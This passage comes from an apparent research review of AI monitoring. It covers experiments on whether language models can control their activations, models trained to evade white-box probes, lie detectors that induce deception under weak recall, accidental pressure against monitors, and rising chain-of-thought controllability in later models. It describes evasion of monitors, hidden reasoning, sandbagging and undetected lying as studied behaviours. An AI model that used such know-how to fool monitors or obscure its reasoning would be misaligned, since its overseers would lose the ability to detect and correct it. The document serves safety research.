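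Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the models could have done this without any access to their activations. If sentences about helping people are labelled 1 and sentences about harming them are labelled 0, a model can tell from the examples what kind of sentence to write, and writing a kind sentence produces the matching activations by itself. Having the researchers supply the sentence doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the model may still be planning a kind sentence of its own while their text stands in its reply. Lindsey raises much the same concern about Ji-An and colleagues' work and admits that it applies to the aquarium experiment too.

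Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. They told four open-weight models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, without explaining where the score came from. A probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth computed the score from the model's activations. A higher probe output raised the score in some sessions and lowered it in others, and in a third group the scores were random.

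Probe outputs for sentiment drifted upwards over the turns in all three kinds of session, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly suggested that the models were controlling them. The researchers instead compared the sessions that rewarded high outputs with those that rewarded low ones. They found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and type of measurement. The effects were all below half a standard deviation. More than half of the 45 involved sentiment, and 19 came from one model, Qwen3-8B.

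Aoki and colleagues read this as a failure to show reliable control, which seems fair. But the findings are not entirely negative, since 45 of 120 results were positive even after correcting for multiple tests, far more than chance would normally produce. They also say that failing their test does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

#### Separating the writer from the subject

In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tried to settle the dispute in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by separating two roles, which can be filled by the same model or by different ones. The "writer" produces the sentences and sees the score, while the "subject" supplies the activations that determine it.

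A model that gets a high score when writing for itself may just be good at guessing which sentences score well. An outsider writing for the same model can guess equally well but has no access to the model's activations. If the model scores higher than an equally skilled outsider, access to its own activations is a plausible reason.

To define "equally skilled", Baldelli and colleagues fit a simple model to all the pairs in which writer and subject differ:

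expected shift = average shift + skill of the writer + susceptibility of the subject

Suppose the average is 4 points, model A does 6 points better than average as a writer, and its activations move 1 point more than average whoever is writing. The formula predicts that A will move its own score by 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 points. A result of 11 would mean that access to its own activations added nothing, while a result of 16 would leave 5 points unexplained.

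Five models played both roles in every combination, using 42 scoring rules. The researchers chose most of these rules so that their link to the text would be hard to guess. On the scale used, 100 points cover the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of ordinary sentences. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But they moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model moved its own scores significantly more than predicted. The objection from Aoki and colleagues holds up, at least as an explanation for much of the effect, because models can learn from a conversation which sentences to write even when the scoring rule is obscure.

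A model could change how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it, and the formula would count this as susceptibility. So Baldelli and colleagues also placed a fixed sentence in the model's reply at every turn, for 30 turns, and asked the model to raise the score in some sessions and lower it in others. They then subtracted the results of matching sessions in which the scores were random. Because the text was fixed, any remaining difference between the "raise" and "lower" sessions must come from the model's processing.

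The gap was within 0.2 points of zero for seven of the ten models. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation on this scale is about 21 points, so even the largest gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Telling the models how the score worked made no difference to the two Qwen models. Gemma-4-31B showed its effect at the end of the sessions only when it was told this.

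Six of these ten models also appear in the benchmark, and a good score there did not predict success here.

| Model | Overall score (Kowalski and colleagues) | Suppress d′ (Kowalski and colleagues) | Gap on fixed sentences, in points (Baldelli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.456 | 0.56 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.402 | −0.01 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.249 | 1.45 | 0.4 |
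| Gemma 4 12B | 0.175 | 0.44 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.136 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.072 | 0.15 | within 0.2 of zero |

Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest that activating a named concept and adjusting activations in response to an unexplained score are different abilities. Activating a named concept can produce very large effects, and may require little more than carrying a word forward from the prompt. Responding to the score requires the model to connect a number in the conversation with something in its own processing, and the models that can do this at all can barely do it.

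### When the monitor has nothing to find

Both studies also tested monitors, and their results seem to conflict. At a 1% false-positive rate, Kowalski and colleagues' probes flagged only 5–21% of trials in which the prompt told a model not to think about a concept. Baldelli and colleagues used sentences that a safety monitor would flag, and found that none of eight models learned to lower the monitor's score, though one could raise it.

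The conflict largely disappears if we consider what each monitor should have reported. A model copying a sentence about a crowded bus doesn't need to think about bread. If it is told not to think about bread, and a monitor then finds no trace of bread in its activations, the monitor may be right.

Kowalski and colleagues set the threshold so that the probes flagged 1% of the trials in which the prompt never mentioned the concept. If an instruction not to think about bread left no trace, the probes should flag about 1% of those trials too, but they flagged at least five times as many. One interpretation is that the probes were detecting a faint trace of the instruction, and there may have been nothing else to detect.

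Changing a concept's activation would count as evasion only if the model were using the concept. The card player from the previous section touched his ear whenever he held good cards, so asking him to keep his hand down while he holds bad ones doesn't test whether he can break the habit.

The experiment can't distinguish an absent concept from a well-hidden one, so the models may have represented bread in some form that all the tools missed. Absence is the simpler explanation. A model needs some access to the instruction to obey it for a whole sentence, but a transformer can attend to the prompt at every token, so it doesn't have to keep representing the forbidden word as it writes.

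Baldelli and colleagues' test comes closer to evasion because the text contains what the monitor looks for. The fixed sentence used with a truthfulness monitor, for instance, is false. The models' failure to lower the score is some evidence that they can't hide on request, but it isn't very strong. The researchers put the sentence into the model's reply, and a model that repeats a falsehood on instruction isn't necessarily lying. The monitors' scores also drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random, which could hide a small effect in either direction.

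The replication of Lindsey's work comes closest to testing a model that has something to hide. It includes a test of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) and reports that the model could not evade a deception probe when told to suppress its signal. This is what we would expect if premise 2 is true, but a forum post about a single set-up with current open-weight models is weak evidence for a general claim.

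A better test would give the model a silent task that depends on the concept, and check both the model's answer and the monitor's reading. Gurnee and colleagues' arithmetic prompt does half of this: the lens shows the model working towards "seven" while it copies an unrelated sentence. If a model told to keep the working out of its activations could still give the right answer afterwards, and the lens showed nothing, it would have both control and capacity. If it could clear the readout only by getting the sum wrong, that would favour the load-bearing argument.

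Premise 2 is too strong. Present models can strengthen a named concept in their activations, control how strong it gets, and bring it back down to normal. But nobody has shown a model doing this, on request alone, to a thought it is using. Even if a model could do this with bread, it might not be able to with deception, which Kowalski and colleagues think may be spread more widely through the activations and so be harder to control.

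In their results, control was strongest in the deeper layers, and models could not aim it at particular layers or kinds of token, so a monitor could read from places where control is weak. Gurnee and colleagues report that instructions of this kind changed the part of the activations that the lens reads, but not how the rest represented the text. A monitor that reads the rest might be harder for a model to influence.

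### Whether control grows with capability

The inability is reassuring about future models only if it also lasts, and the evidence on whether it will is mixed. Newer models tend to do worse on the benchmark. In Lindsey's experiment, the older and weaker Claude models also usually showed a larger difference between "think" and "don't think". The open-weight replication found no trend with size. But when Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to think about something, larger models tended to succeed more, and the Olmo scores rose during training.

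In the neurofeedback study, the three models that showed any control on fixed sentences all come from recent families and have at least 27 billion parameters. Two smaller models from the same families, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, showed no control, nor did the older Qwen3-32B. This could be the start of a trend or a coincidence of which ten models the researchers picked.

These experiments may disagree because they measure different things. Carrying a named word forward appears early and is common even in tiny models, so it has little room to grow with capability. Steering by an unexplained score is rare and weak, and has so far appeared only in fairly capable models. The second ability would matter more for evading a monitor whose workings the model doesn't know.

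All the scores are also minimum estimates, because Kowalski and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for the task or search for prompts that work better. Fine-tuning can do much more ("What happens when models are trained against a monitor" covers this). They designed the benchmark as a counterpart to tests of whether models can control their written reasoning, on which OpenAI reports success rates between 0.1% and 15.4% for frontier models. The two scales aren't comparable, so we can't conclude that models control their activations better than their chains of thought.

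One commenter on a forum post about the benchmark, *Measuring activation control in LLMs*, asks whether research on introspection is itself a hazard. A model that could both understand and control its own internal states might defeat every current interpretability method. Baldelli and colleagues' results make this concern less pressing for now, since none of the models they tested gained a measurable advantage when the score came from its own activations.

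Neither Kowalski and colleagues nor Baldelli and colleagues tested a closed frontier model, because only the laboratory that built such a model can record its activations. The largest model in the neurofeedback study has 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's two papers cover closed models, but they came before both studies and include neither the benchmark's full set of measures nor a score for the model to learn from. No laboratory appears to have published such a test of its leading models since.

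## What happens when models are trained against a monitor

Present models can barely change their activations in response to a score in a prompt, but in training an optimiser adjusts the network's weights directly. If the training score drops whenever a monitor flags something, the optimiser can change the activations so that the monitor no longer flags them, even if the model has no control over them and no information that the monitor exists.

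Researchers have trained models against white-box monitors for two purposes. Some trained models to evade a monitor while keeping up the behaviour it should detect, to test whether the monitor would fail. Others used the monitor's output as a training signal to remove the behaviour. The pessimistic inference relies mainly on the first kind of experiment, but the second is a better guide to what happens when nobody is aiming for evasion.

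### Stress tests

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that many white-box monitors fail under optimisation aimed directly at evading them, though on one complex task evasion made the model perform worse. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that models of 7 to 14 billion parameters could learn to evade some kinds of probe but not others. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that learned evasion can extend to monitors not used in training.

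For at least some monitors, these results support premise 1 of the pessimistic inference, that trained models can evade monitors. Bailey and colleagues give an explanation much like premise 2, that a model can represent a concept or carry out a behaviour using a broad range of activations. The evasion of unseen monitors also fits this explanation, since a trick that exploited one probe's quirks would probably not work on another.

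But this flexibility has limits. Some probes kept working in Gupta and Jenner's tests, and Bailey and colleagues found a loss of performance, as FAR.AI's load-bearing argument predicts.

### Using a probe as a teacher

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to make models less harmful and more honest. The probes supplied the only signal about what to improve. The models saw no examples of good answers and received no reward based on the text they produced.

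The researchers compared two ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe stays as it was when they fitted it to the original model. A refitted probe gets further training on the changed model, in this case after every update. Each step of the training went as follows:

1. The model writes answers to 16 prompts, half of them chosen to bring out the unwanted behaviour.
2. The probe gives every token of the answers a score z, which is positive if the activations look harmful or dishonest.
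3. The optimiser adjusts a small add-on to the model's weights to reduce the loss.
4. If the probe is a refitted one, the researchers train it some more on the model's new activations, using the same labelled texts as before.

The loss has two parts:

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

The first part is the probe penalty. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, a token at −0.4 adds 0.6, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing, so training has no reason to lower a token's score past −1. (Some runs summed the penalties from 16 probes.) Drift measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on ordinary, harmless instructions. It is calculated as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The number β sets how much drift counts. Without the drift term, training could reduce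 the probe penalty by wrecking the model.

For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no training to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. They then gave the trained models 40 harmful requests, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help). All the trained models in the table kept at least 95% of their original performance on tests of general ability.

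| Model | Before training | One frozen probe | One refitted probe | 16 frozen probes | 16 refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B without refusals | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, meaning the probes no longer detected a problem, but the models still gave harmful answers. Training with refitted probes removed most of the harmfulness. With 16 refitted probes, Llama scored lower for harmfulness than the ordinary version with its safety training intact, which scored 0.09 on the same requests.

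The low scores are less impressive when we look at the answers. The retrained models almost never refused outright. Llama's response to a request for a bomb-making tutorial described a "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, was broken text. A probe penalty steers the optimiser away from what the probe detects without specifying what a good answer would be.

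In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, and tested it on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark. In MASK, a model is first asked plainly what it believes, then pressured to contradict that belief, for instance with a demand for an article proving that the *T. rex* never existed. The share of answers consistent with the model's stated belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one refitted probe, and to 0.70 or 0.75 with a set of them, and these answers stayed coherent.

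The researchers chose the best snapshot from each run using the same 100 prompts, so the gains are probably slightly overstated. They also don't report a run with frozen probes for honesty, so the comparison between frozen and refitted probes is based on harmfulness alone.

### How a frozen probe fails

The two-number probe from the first section, which flags an activation (x, y) if 2x + y is above 5.5, illustrates what happened to the frozen probes. On the nine new texts, its recall was 75% and its AUROC was 0.85. Suppose training lowers x by 2 for every text, so every score falls by 4. The highest score drops from 9 to 5, so the probe flags nothing and its recall is 0%. But the order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.85, and lowering the threshold to 1.5 would restore the original performance.

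In Llama, harmful and harmless answers moved together along the probe's direction until both were on the "safe" side of the threshold, but they stayed separable throughout. When the researchers fitted a new probe to the models that had evaded a frozen one, its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models.

This counts as evasion because the behaviour continued without the monitor flagging it, but the models had hidden very little. The failure came mostly from this monitor's fixed threshold, so it is poor evidence for premise 2 of the pessimistic inference. It also shows why AUROC alone is a bad way to check whether a probe still works after training.

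When the researchers refitted the probe during training, the optimiser could no longer reduce the penalty by shifting all the activations in one direction, because each refit adjusted for the shift. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees over training, so the final direction could have almost nothing in common with the original. Changing what the model wrote apparently became the easiest remaining way to reduce the penalty.

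The model could satisfy the probe by behaving better because nothing in the loss rewarded harmful answers. In the stress tests, the experimenters wanted the monitored behaviour to continue, which may explain why refitting looks so much less effective there. Bailey and colleagues report that repeatedly retraining the monitor did not stop the failures. Refitting seems to work when the model can satisfy the probe by behaving better, but we can't rely on it when something else in training rewards bad behaviour.

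### What a new probe can still read

To test whether the improved models were still readable, the researchers fitted new linear probes from scratch to the models that had trained against refitted probes. The new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 for the original Qwen model. The researchers conclude that training against a probe doesn't have to spoil later monitoring.

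The result is encouraging but narrow. The models have at most 14 billion parameters, and training lasted no more than 50 steps. The main test used texts from the same collection as the probes' training data, which is the easiest case for a probe. On an independent set of harmful and harmless texts, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.99, close to its level before training. On MASK, the benchmark on which honesty had improved, a dishonesty probe reached only 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Because the probe was weak from the start, its scores are little evidence about whether the remaining lies were still readable.

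The new probes learn from a fixed set of labelled answers, which the trained model reads but did not write. A high AUROC therefore means that the model's activations still differ between harmful and harmless text, but not that they would reveal the model's own misconduct. When the researchers ran a new probe on one of Llama's innocent "bomb" recipes, the probe gave the highest score to the word "bomb", which suggests that it partly detects a topic.

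The improvement was also fragile. The researchers fine-tuned the retrained Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 (as measured by a newer version of the judge) to 0.83 in the model that had trained against 16 refitted probes, but only from 0.11 to 0.12 in the ordinary Llama, which had conventional safety training. One explanation, which the researchers haven't tested, is that new training easily overrides a small add-on. If so, a developer who trains a model further after this would have to recheck both its behaviour and the probe.

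### When a detector produces honesty

A developer can also use a probe in training without running it on the model being trained. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question and two answers, one of which contradicts the facts. They simulated cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive ones, who check. They used a probe on the original model's activations to choose which answers the expensive labellers saw.

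In this scheme an undetected lie is worth 2 points, a true answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. Lying still pays if the model gets away with it. If the detector's recall is r, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2 × (1 − r) − 1 × r = 2 − 3r

which beats the honest model's 1 point only when r is below one third. So if models learned nothing about which lies get through, a detector that catches half of them should be good enough.

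Some models were trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces the better ones. These models became overwhelmingly deceptive once the detector's recall fell below roughly 70–75%, which suggests that they had learned which lies the detector would miss. In one run with a recall of 57%, 93% of the model's answers were lies, compared with 8% in a run with a recall of 95%.

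Cundy and Gleave identify three things that decided the outcome:

- Detector quality. A threshold with one false alarm in 1,000 gave a recall of about 70%, and one false alarm in 100 gave about 91%. The choice between honesty and deception could therefore depend on how many false alarms a developer will put up with.
- The training algorithm. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the model never gets to try out lies and see which ones succeed. At realistic recalls, it kept lies below 25%.
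- Regularisation, meaning a penalty for moving away from a trusted model, like the drift term above. At a recall of about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, and a weak one let undetected lies reach about 90%.

Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that detectors need a level of recall that is hard to achieve. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims fell far short of that level on realistic agent tasks, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two studies' tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but it would be optimistic to assume that a laboratory's detectors always have recall above 90%.

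In this experiment, the detector read the original model's activations as that model processed the trained model's answers, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not affect it. The trained model learned to write lies that the detector missed, partly because of their wording. This is closer to fooling a reader than to a model hiding its internal activations. Many of these lies still scored well above honest answers, and a lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms.

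In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried both arrangements on Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. In one, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, a probe picked the least and most toxic of the five, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and a probe fitted to the trained model had an AUROC of 0.926. When ten probes chose the pairs, the figures were 15% and 0.992.

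In the other arrangement, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments while adding a frozen probe's score to the loss. This barely reduced toxicity, from 38% of replies without the probe to 35% with it. The probe's AUROC was 0.942 after this training, compared with 0.974 after training without the probe. Refitting the probe raised its AUROC to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the scores mostly shifted downwards without changing order, as they did in Llama.

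Most surprisingly, a newly fitted probe reached only 0.770 after a comparison run in which a text classifier, rather than a probe, chose the preferred replies. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's choices encourages a model to keep the features the probe uses. The drop may also be an example of a passive obstacle, since nothing rewarded the model for making toxicity harder to read. But they ran each version once and describe the results as noisy, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it much.

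The table compares the arrangements by which model's activations the detector reads.

| Training | Activations the detector reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detector decides which answers get checked (Cundy and Gleave) | Original model's | Honest or deceptive, depending on recall, algorithm and regularisation |
| Probe picks preferred replies (Wehner and Fritz) | Original model's | Less toxicity; new probes stay accurate |
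| Frozen probe adds a penalty (Wehner and Fritz) | Trained model's | Little less toxicity; slight evasion, which refitting reverses |
| Frozen probe supplies the penalty (*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*) | Trained model's | Evasion; much of the harmfulness remains, but new probes detect it |
| Refitted probe supplies the penalty (*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*) | Trained model's | Less harmfulness and dishonesty; new probes stay accurate |

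If the detector reads only the original model, training puts no direct pressure on the new model's activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach, using probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting its made-up claims. This protects the readability of the activations, but Cundy and Gleave's results show that it doesn't prevent lies good enough to fool the detector.

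Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, applied deception probes to reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, such as whether code passes tests. According to the summary in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, they also found that training against a probe can lead to evasion or to better behaviour, depending on the same three factors.

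Some people think developers should never train on interpretability signals. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025, because it risks destroying the tools that would reveal whether it had worked. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, replies that the technique might be very helpful for safety and that it would be a mistake not to find out, though he doesn't claim it will turn out to be a good idea. The evidence so far favours research over a blanket ban, but it doesn't justify using the technique on a frontier model, where a mistake could leave the developer with a model that is both deceptive and hard to read.

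### Existence proof and forecast

The stress tests are existence proofs. They show that some settings of a network's weights, or some states of its activations, allow the unwanted behaviour to continue without the monitor detecting it. For many monitors, this rules out the possibility that harmful behaviour always requires activations the monitor can recognise.

A forecast would also require that a model reach such a state without anyone steering it there. In the stress tests, the experimenters chose evasion as the goal and gave the optimiser feedback on whether it was succeeding. Gupta and Jenner describe their work as primarily a stress test, not a realistic assessment of what ordinary reinforcement learning would do, though they add that it suggests similar risks might exist there.

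When a model learns to evade a monitor after many training attempts, with feedback whenever it gets closer, this shows that the monitor can be evaded. To predict whether another model will evade it, we also need to know whether that model will get such feedback. The neurofeedback experiments in the previous section gave models feedback without training them, and the feedback barely helped.

The same distinction applies to encouraging results. The refitted probes show that a model trained against a probe can become more honest and stay readable, but not that this usually happens. The researchers leave open whether it would hold under stronger optimisation.

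### Pressure that nobody intended

Ordinary training may accidentally supply both the goal and the feedback. Gupta and Jenner give the example of developers who collect the problematic cases that a monitor flagged during deployment and retrain the model on them. The monitor's flags then affect how the model is trained, even though nobody decided to train against the monitor.

This could happen without the model planning anything. Suppose a model cheats in two ways, A and B, each of which occurs 100 times a month at first, and the monitor catches 90% of A and 10% of B. Suppose also that the developer retrains the model each month on the flagged cases, and that this reduces each kind of cheating by the share the monitor caught.

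| | Cheating of kind A | Cheating of kind B | Total | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| After one round | 10 | 90 | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 81 | 82 | 9 | 11% |

Alarms have dropped by 91% but cheating by only 59%, and nearly all the remaining cheating is the kind the monitor misses. Choosing among several candidate models by their number of alarms would have a similar effect.

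The example assumes that retraining on A does not affect B. If the model learns a more general lesson from the flagged cases, such as not to cheat, both kinds will decline, as intended. But the result could also be worse than the table suggests. If cheating is rewarded in training because it passes the tests, the unflagged kind may increase and replace the flagged kind. Cundy and Gleave's simulated labellers created this kind of incentive, and the GRPO models learned to exploit it when the detector missed enough lies. They point out that giving human labellers a probe-based "deception alarm" would amount to the same procedure, so a developer could easily set this up without thinking of it as training against a monitor.

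The accidental route is weaker than the stress tests in one respect, because training receives only a single verdict on a whole answer, perhaps weeks later, with no information about which activations caused it. Such a signal can favour one kind of misconduct or one wording over another. It is less clear whether it could also teach a model to carry out the same misconduct with different activations, and none of these experiments shows that it can.

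FAR.AI's Deception Team doubts that ordinary reinforcement learning does much to make models evade probes. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the team reports that its recent work found a "surprising lack of optimization against probes". It doesn't name that work, but probably means *The Obfuscation Atlas*, since Gleave and Cundy co-wrote it and the setting is the same. The team has a stake in white-box methods, and the finding covers only one kind of training, but it is the closest thing to direct evidence on the question.

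Outsiders cannot easily tell how often laboratories let monitor verdicts feed back into training. Nanda thinks using internals in frontier training is currently so cumbersome that he sees no imminent risk or benefit. But he is referring to deliberate use, and retraining on flagged cases requires no changes to the training software. FAR.AI's team asks laboratories to be more open about how they pursue alignment in the later stages of training, and to share what they know about how well their monitoring works at scale.

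A developer can watch for the problem by checking some of the activity the monitor doesn't flag, as OpenAI does for its probes with a random 5% sample. In the invented case, alarms would fall from 100 to 9 over two rounds, while the missed cases found by a 5% check would fall only from about five a month to about four. If alarms fall steeply and missed cases don't, the model has probably learned which misconduct the monitor misses. The check works only if reviewers can recognise misconduct without the probe's help, which may be hardest with the kind of deception the probe was built to detect.

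## How quickly models gained control over their written reasoning

Present models' weak control over their activations is reassuring about future models only if that control stays weak. Nobody has tracked activation control across successive frontier models, but OpenAI has tracked how well models control their chain of thought. In March 2026, it found that models mostly couldn't control what they wrote while reasoning, and took this as a reason to trust monitors that read the text. It then repeated the test on later models, and within about six months it found that they had more control.

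### The CoT-Control study

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argued that models that reason in human language give overseers an unusual opportunity to monitor their reasoning for an intention to misbehave. The researchers warned that this opportunity might be fragile.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* examines one way monitoring could fail, in which models become able to reshape or obscure their written reasoning when they know that someone is reading it. To measure this ability, the researchers built CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks that each combine a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. Three of the benchmarks contain exam-style questions (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE), one tests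 the use of software tools (BFCL), and one tests bug fixing in real code (SWE-bench Verified). The instruction might be to reason only in lowercase, to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or to add a given word to every sentence.

A model's controllability is the share of its reasoning texts that follow the instruction. The final answer doesn't count, so a model that reasons normally and then answers in lowercase fails the lowercase task.

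The researchers tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction, and many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued to do so.

Larger open-weight models controlled their reasoning somewhat better than smaller ones, though the advantage tapered off. Control got worse with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. The score of one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model fell by more than a factor of ten during that training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

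OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk to chain-of-thought monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It called the tasks a proxy, because the ideal test would use models with misaligned goals of their own. It described the test as a "canary eval", meaning an early warning, and promised to publish scores for new frontier models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

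OpenAI's results gave some reason to expect that future models will also have little control over their written reasoning. Developers were training models with more reinforcement learning and letting them reason for longer, and in the study both were associated with less control. However, OpenAI stopped short of fully drawing that conclusion.

### The scores that followed

The first sign of change was a small increase that OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6. For reasoning texts of about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model from the same family, scored about as low as the earlier models. OpenAI said it was investigating why Sol had improved.

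GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the models on shorter texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, where control is easier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, ran its own test and also found a large increase in control.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
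|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about 5,000 tokens, all five benchmarks | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% | – |
| OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens, exam-style questions only | – | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| AISI's test | – | – | 48% | 93% |

Scores can be compared only within a row. The fair comparison is therefore between 1.7% and 60.9%. The 15.4% from March can't be compared with September's 60.9%, because the March figures cover texts of all lengths. Leaving out the tool and coding tasks probably makes little difference, since OpenAI found that results on the exam-style questions closely tracked those on the full set. The increase also appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

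Texts of equal length may not come from equally hard questions. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra wrote much shorter reasoning than Sol at the same effort setting, so a 1,000-token text from Astra may come from a harder question than one of the same length from Sol. This could distort the comparison somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

#### How sudden the change was

The scoring may exaggerate how suddenly control improved. A text counts only if it follows the instruction, so presumably a single lapse can spoil it. Suppose that a model keeps to the instruction in each stretch of 100 tokens with probability p, and that a lapse in one stretch doesn't affect the others. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tokens is then

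score = p¹⁰

Scores of 1.7%, 16.1% and 60.9% would correspond to about a 33%, 17% and 5% chance of a lapse in any one stretch. That decline looks much more like steady progress than the rise in scores does.

This formula is too simple. It predicts that Sol would succeed on about one text in 10,000 at 5,000 tokens, but OpenAI measured 1.3% on a slightly different set of tasks, so some instructions must be much easier to sustain than others. The calculation still shows that a model can score near zero even when its skill is already fairly well developed. Tests of activation control mostly report averages instead of passes and failures, so they should detect gradual improvement better.

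The low early scores may also reflect some reluctance to comply. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.5 often debated at length whether to obey an instruction about its reasoning, while Sol either followed the instruction directly or failed without much discussion. In one of OpenAI's examples, three models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 called the instruction weird, considered writing no analysis at all, and then reasoned with normal capitalization. Sol briefly considered avoiding letters altogether, then switched to a line of mostly mathematical symbols. Astra wrote its whole derivation in alternating capitals. All three chose the right answer.

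If a model debates whether to comply and then doesn't, that doesn't prove that it can't. So even when researchers ask for the behaviour directly, it can be hard to tell whether a model is unable to do it or chooses not to. Choosing not to comply probably doesn't explain most of the early failures, though, because many models in the March study acknowledged the instruction and still broke it.

### Why control increased

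OpenAI hasn't found the cause. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, while the small Olmo model's decreased. The company is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture aren't responsible. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* mentions a report in The Information that a new technique had improved the model's performance and might have made its thoughts less transparent. OpenAI disputes that report.

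One clue is that control increased together with the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. AISI measures this ability with mathematics competition problems that the model must answer immediately, so all of its working has to happen in its activations. A model's time horizon is the number of minutes a strong student would need for problems that the model solves half the time. In September, AISI put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6. It warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score.

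Other researchers also found a large increase, though its size is quite uncertain. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks from different fields to estimate a horizon of roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5, and found that horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019. A later forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates Astra's horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra does so well that a reliable one would require longer tasks.

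At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 15 would take about 2.3 years. Astra came out roughly half a year after GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 in between, so even the low end of the probable range is well above the earlier trend.

The two abilities are plausibly linked, because a model that doesn't need its written reasoning to reach an answer can use that space however the instruction asks. In another of OpenAI's examples, models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and dust floating in the air, then answered correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol named their candidate in the reasoning. The question mainly calls for recall, so answering it requires little written reasoning.

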